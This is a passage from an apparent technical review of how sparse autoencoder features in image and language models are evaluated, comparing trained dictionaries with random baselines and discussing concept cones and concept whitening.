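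Groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did, but on the bird images with CLIP, all the autoencoders still scored well below linear classifiers trained with the attribute labels. The embeddings contained information about the attributes that the latents did not isolate.

A match may also reflect something that merely accompanies the attribute. In one dictionary, the four top images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. They kept 2,933 pairs in which a bird's attribute changes, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and 2,534 in which an object disappears from a scene. Their score rises when the group for an added attribute switches on or the group for a removed one switches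 off, and falls when the opposite happens.

Larger dictionaries often matched better but responded worse to these controlled changes. For top-k autoencoders fitted to CLIP on the bird images, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the response also declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four designs. The fourth, the Matryoshka autoencoder, learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, and its response improved up to 2,048 latents. The declines were generally milder with DINOv2.

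Large dictionaries may thus contain latents that fit the labels through context. Some edits were also faulty. In a blind check of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers rejected 10.7 per cent. Since every dictionary was tested on the same pairs, faulty edits probably lower all the scores and do not explain the decline.

### Trained codes against random ones

If a score is as high for an untrained autoencoder as for a trained one, it cannot show that training found meaningful features. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained top-k autoencoder and with random activations. The table shows which scores separated trained from untrained codes:

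| Score | What it measures | Birds | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute matching | Fit between latents and labelled attributes | Yes | Yes |
| Response to controlled changes | Whether matched latents switch on or off correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Monosemanticity Score | Similarity of activating images | No | No |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well latents predict labelled attributes | No | Yes |
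| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay similar in the code | Higher when untrained | Higher when untrained |

The Monosemanticity Score was among the metrics that failed. One reason may be that an untrained top-k code has as many exact zeros as a trained one, so any part of the score that comes from sparsity is the same for both. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all latents, so it may still be useful for comparing latents within one dictionary.

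Korznikov and colleagues used partly random autoencoders as a stricter comparison. They fixed either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2 with an average of 160 active latents:

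| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent | Success in editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model predicting each latent's activity from a description was 90 per cent accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88 per cent accurate for the one whose decoder stayed close to its random starting values.

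Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but which baseline comes closest depends on the task. Among the baselines, the random decoder does best on classification, and the decoder kept near its random start does best on editing. Across three layers in two language models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for classification, and in 20 of 30 for editing.

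The decoder can still learn a great deal while staying near its random start. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when a latent fires, is also trained in this version. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had descriptions that gave more than 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

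The results still show that moderately good scores don't require learned directions. A classifier can reach 69 per cent accuracy with one latent and a random decoder, so an accuracy of 72 per cent is weak evidence that training found the right feature. For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random latents in four layers of CLIP only by looking at pictures. In two layers, some trained latents were clearer than the random ones, but in the other two, many were ambiguous.

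### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues compare sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that predict labelled concepts and then choose a class from those predictions. Both kinds of model learn a direction for each concept and combine the directions with non-negative weights. The set of all such combinations is a cone. If a sparse autoencoder has found the human concepts, its cone should contain the concept bottleneck model's directions, and each of these should be a combination of only a few of the autoencoder's directions.

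The dictionary with the merged parrot atom shows how this can fail. Its atoms are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and its cone contains every direction between them. The direction for "parrot" alone, (0, 1), lies outside the cone because reaching it would require subtracting the bird atom. The closest point in the cone is (0.5, 0.5), which has half the squared length of the target. Rocchi and colleagues call this fraction coverage when they compute it over all supervised concepts.

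They fitted autoencoders to several networks, including the convolutional ResNet-50. The table compares trained top-k autoencoders with random ones for ResNet-50. Variance predicted is the share of variation in the supervised concepts that a linear function of the latents predicts. Alignment is the average correlation between a latent and the supervised concepts most like it.

| Images | Autoencoder | Coverage | Variance predicted | Alignment |
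|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.083 |
| Birds | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.060 |
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.208 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.101 |

Coverage was higher for the random autoencoders because their widely spread directions form a broad cone, so containing the human concepts is not enough to show that the features match them. The trained autoencoders did better on the other two measures, more clearly on ImageNet than on the birds. Dictionaries about twice as large as the layer gave the best balance. Larger ones covered and predicted the supervised concepts better, but their individual latents aligned slightly less with those concepts, a trade-off similar to the one Klotz and colleagues found.

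### Is a mismatch a failure?

Rocchi and colleagues argue that a dictionary is plausible if a small subset of its atoms recovers the concepts that people expect to find, and that the rest may represent something else. By this standard, an average alignment of 0.208 is not necessarily poor, because the average includes atoms that have no counterpart among the labelled concepts. But a large dictionary can easily meet this standard by chance, so meeting it is only informative when compared with a random baseline.

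Some of the unmatched latents may be real discoveries. Any list of annotated concepts, such as Network Dissection's fixed vocabulary, is incomplete, and a network may use visual patterns that have no common name. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched latents capture low-level or background patterns the model relies on, although they did not test this. Such latents and artefacts of training can both match the labels poorly. Better evidence of a real discovery would be that the latent recurs across training runs, responds predictably to new images and changes the network's output when removed.

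A limited amount of supervision may be enough to find particular human concepts. Locatello and colleagues suggest weak forms, such as groups of images that share a property or the order of frames in a video, but do not test them. Concept whitening uses more explicit labels. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) collect example images for each concept and assign each concept to one axis of a layer. The examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main training images need no concept labels.

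The method replaces a batch normalisation layer and has two parts. Whitening first centres the activations, gives every axis the same variance and removes the correlations between axes. Rotating whitened activations leaves them whitened, so the second part is free to choose the rotation. It maximises

```
Σ_j (average activation of concept j's example images on axis j)
```

Suppose that after whitening, images of aeroplanes average (0.6, 0.8) and images of beds average (−0.8, 0.6). If the first axis is assigned to aeroplanes and the second to beds, the averages along the assigned axes sum to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Rotating the axes so that each concept's average lies on its own axis raises the sum to 1 + 1 = 2. The labels thus determine the rotation, which the impossibility theorem leaves open.

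Chen and colleagues report that when they added whitening to networks already trained on large datasets, the networks reached about the same accuracy as the originals within one more pass through the training data. Sparsity and selectivity constraints have often reduced accuracy. But whitening produces uncorrelated axes, which, like the perpendicular directions of Doumanoglou and colleagues, are poorly suited to concepts that usually occur together.

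Labels also cannot make a layer represent a concept that is too complex for it. In early layers, the "aeroplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours. The labels determine only the axes assigned to concepts. In a layer with 512 channels and 10 labelled concepts, the other 502 axes can rotate freely among themselves, and nothing in the method makes them interpretable.
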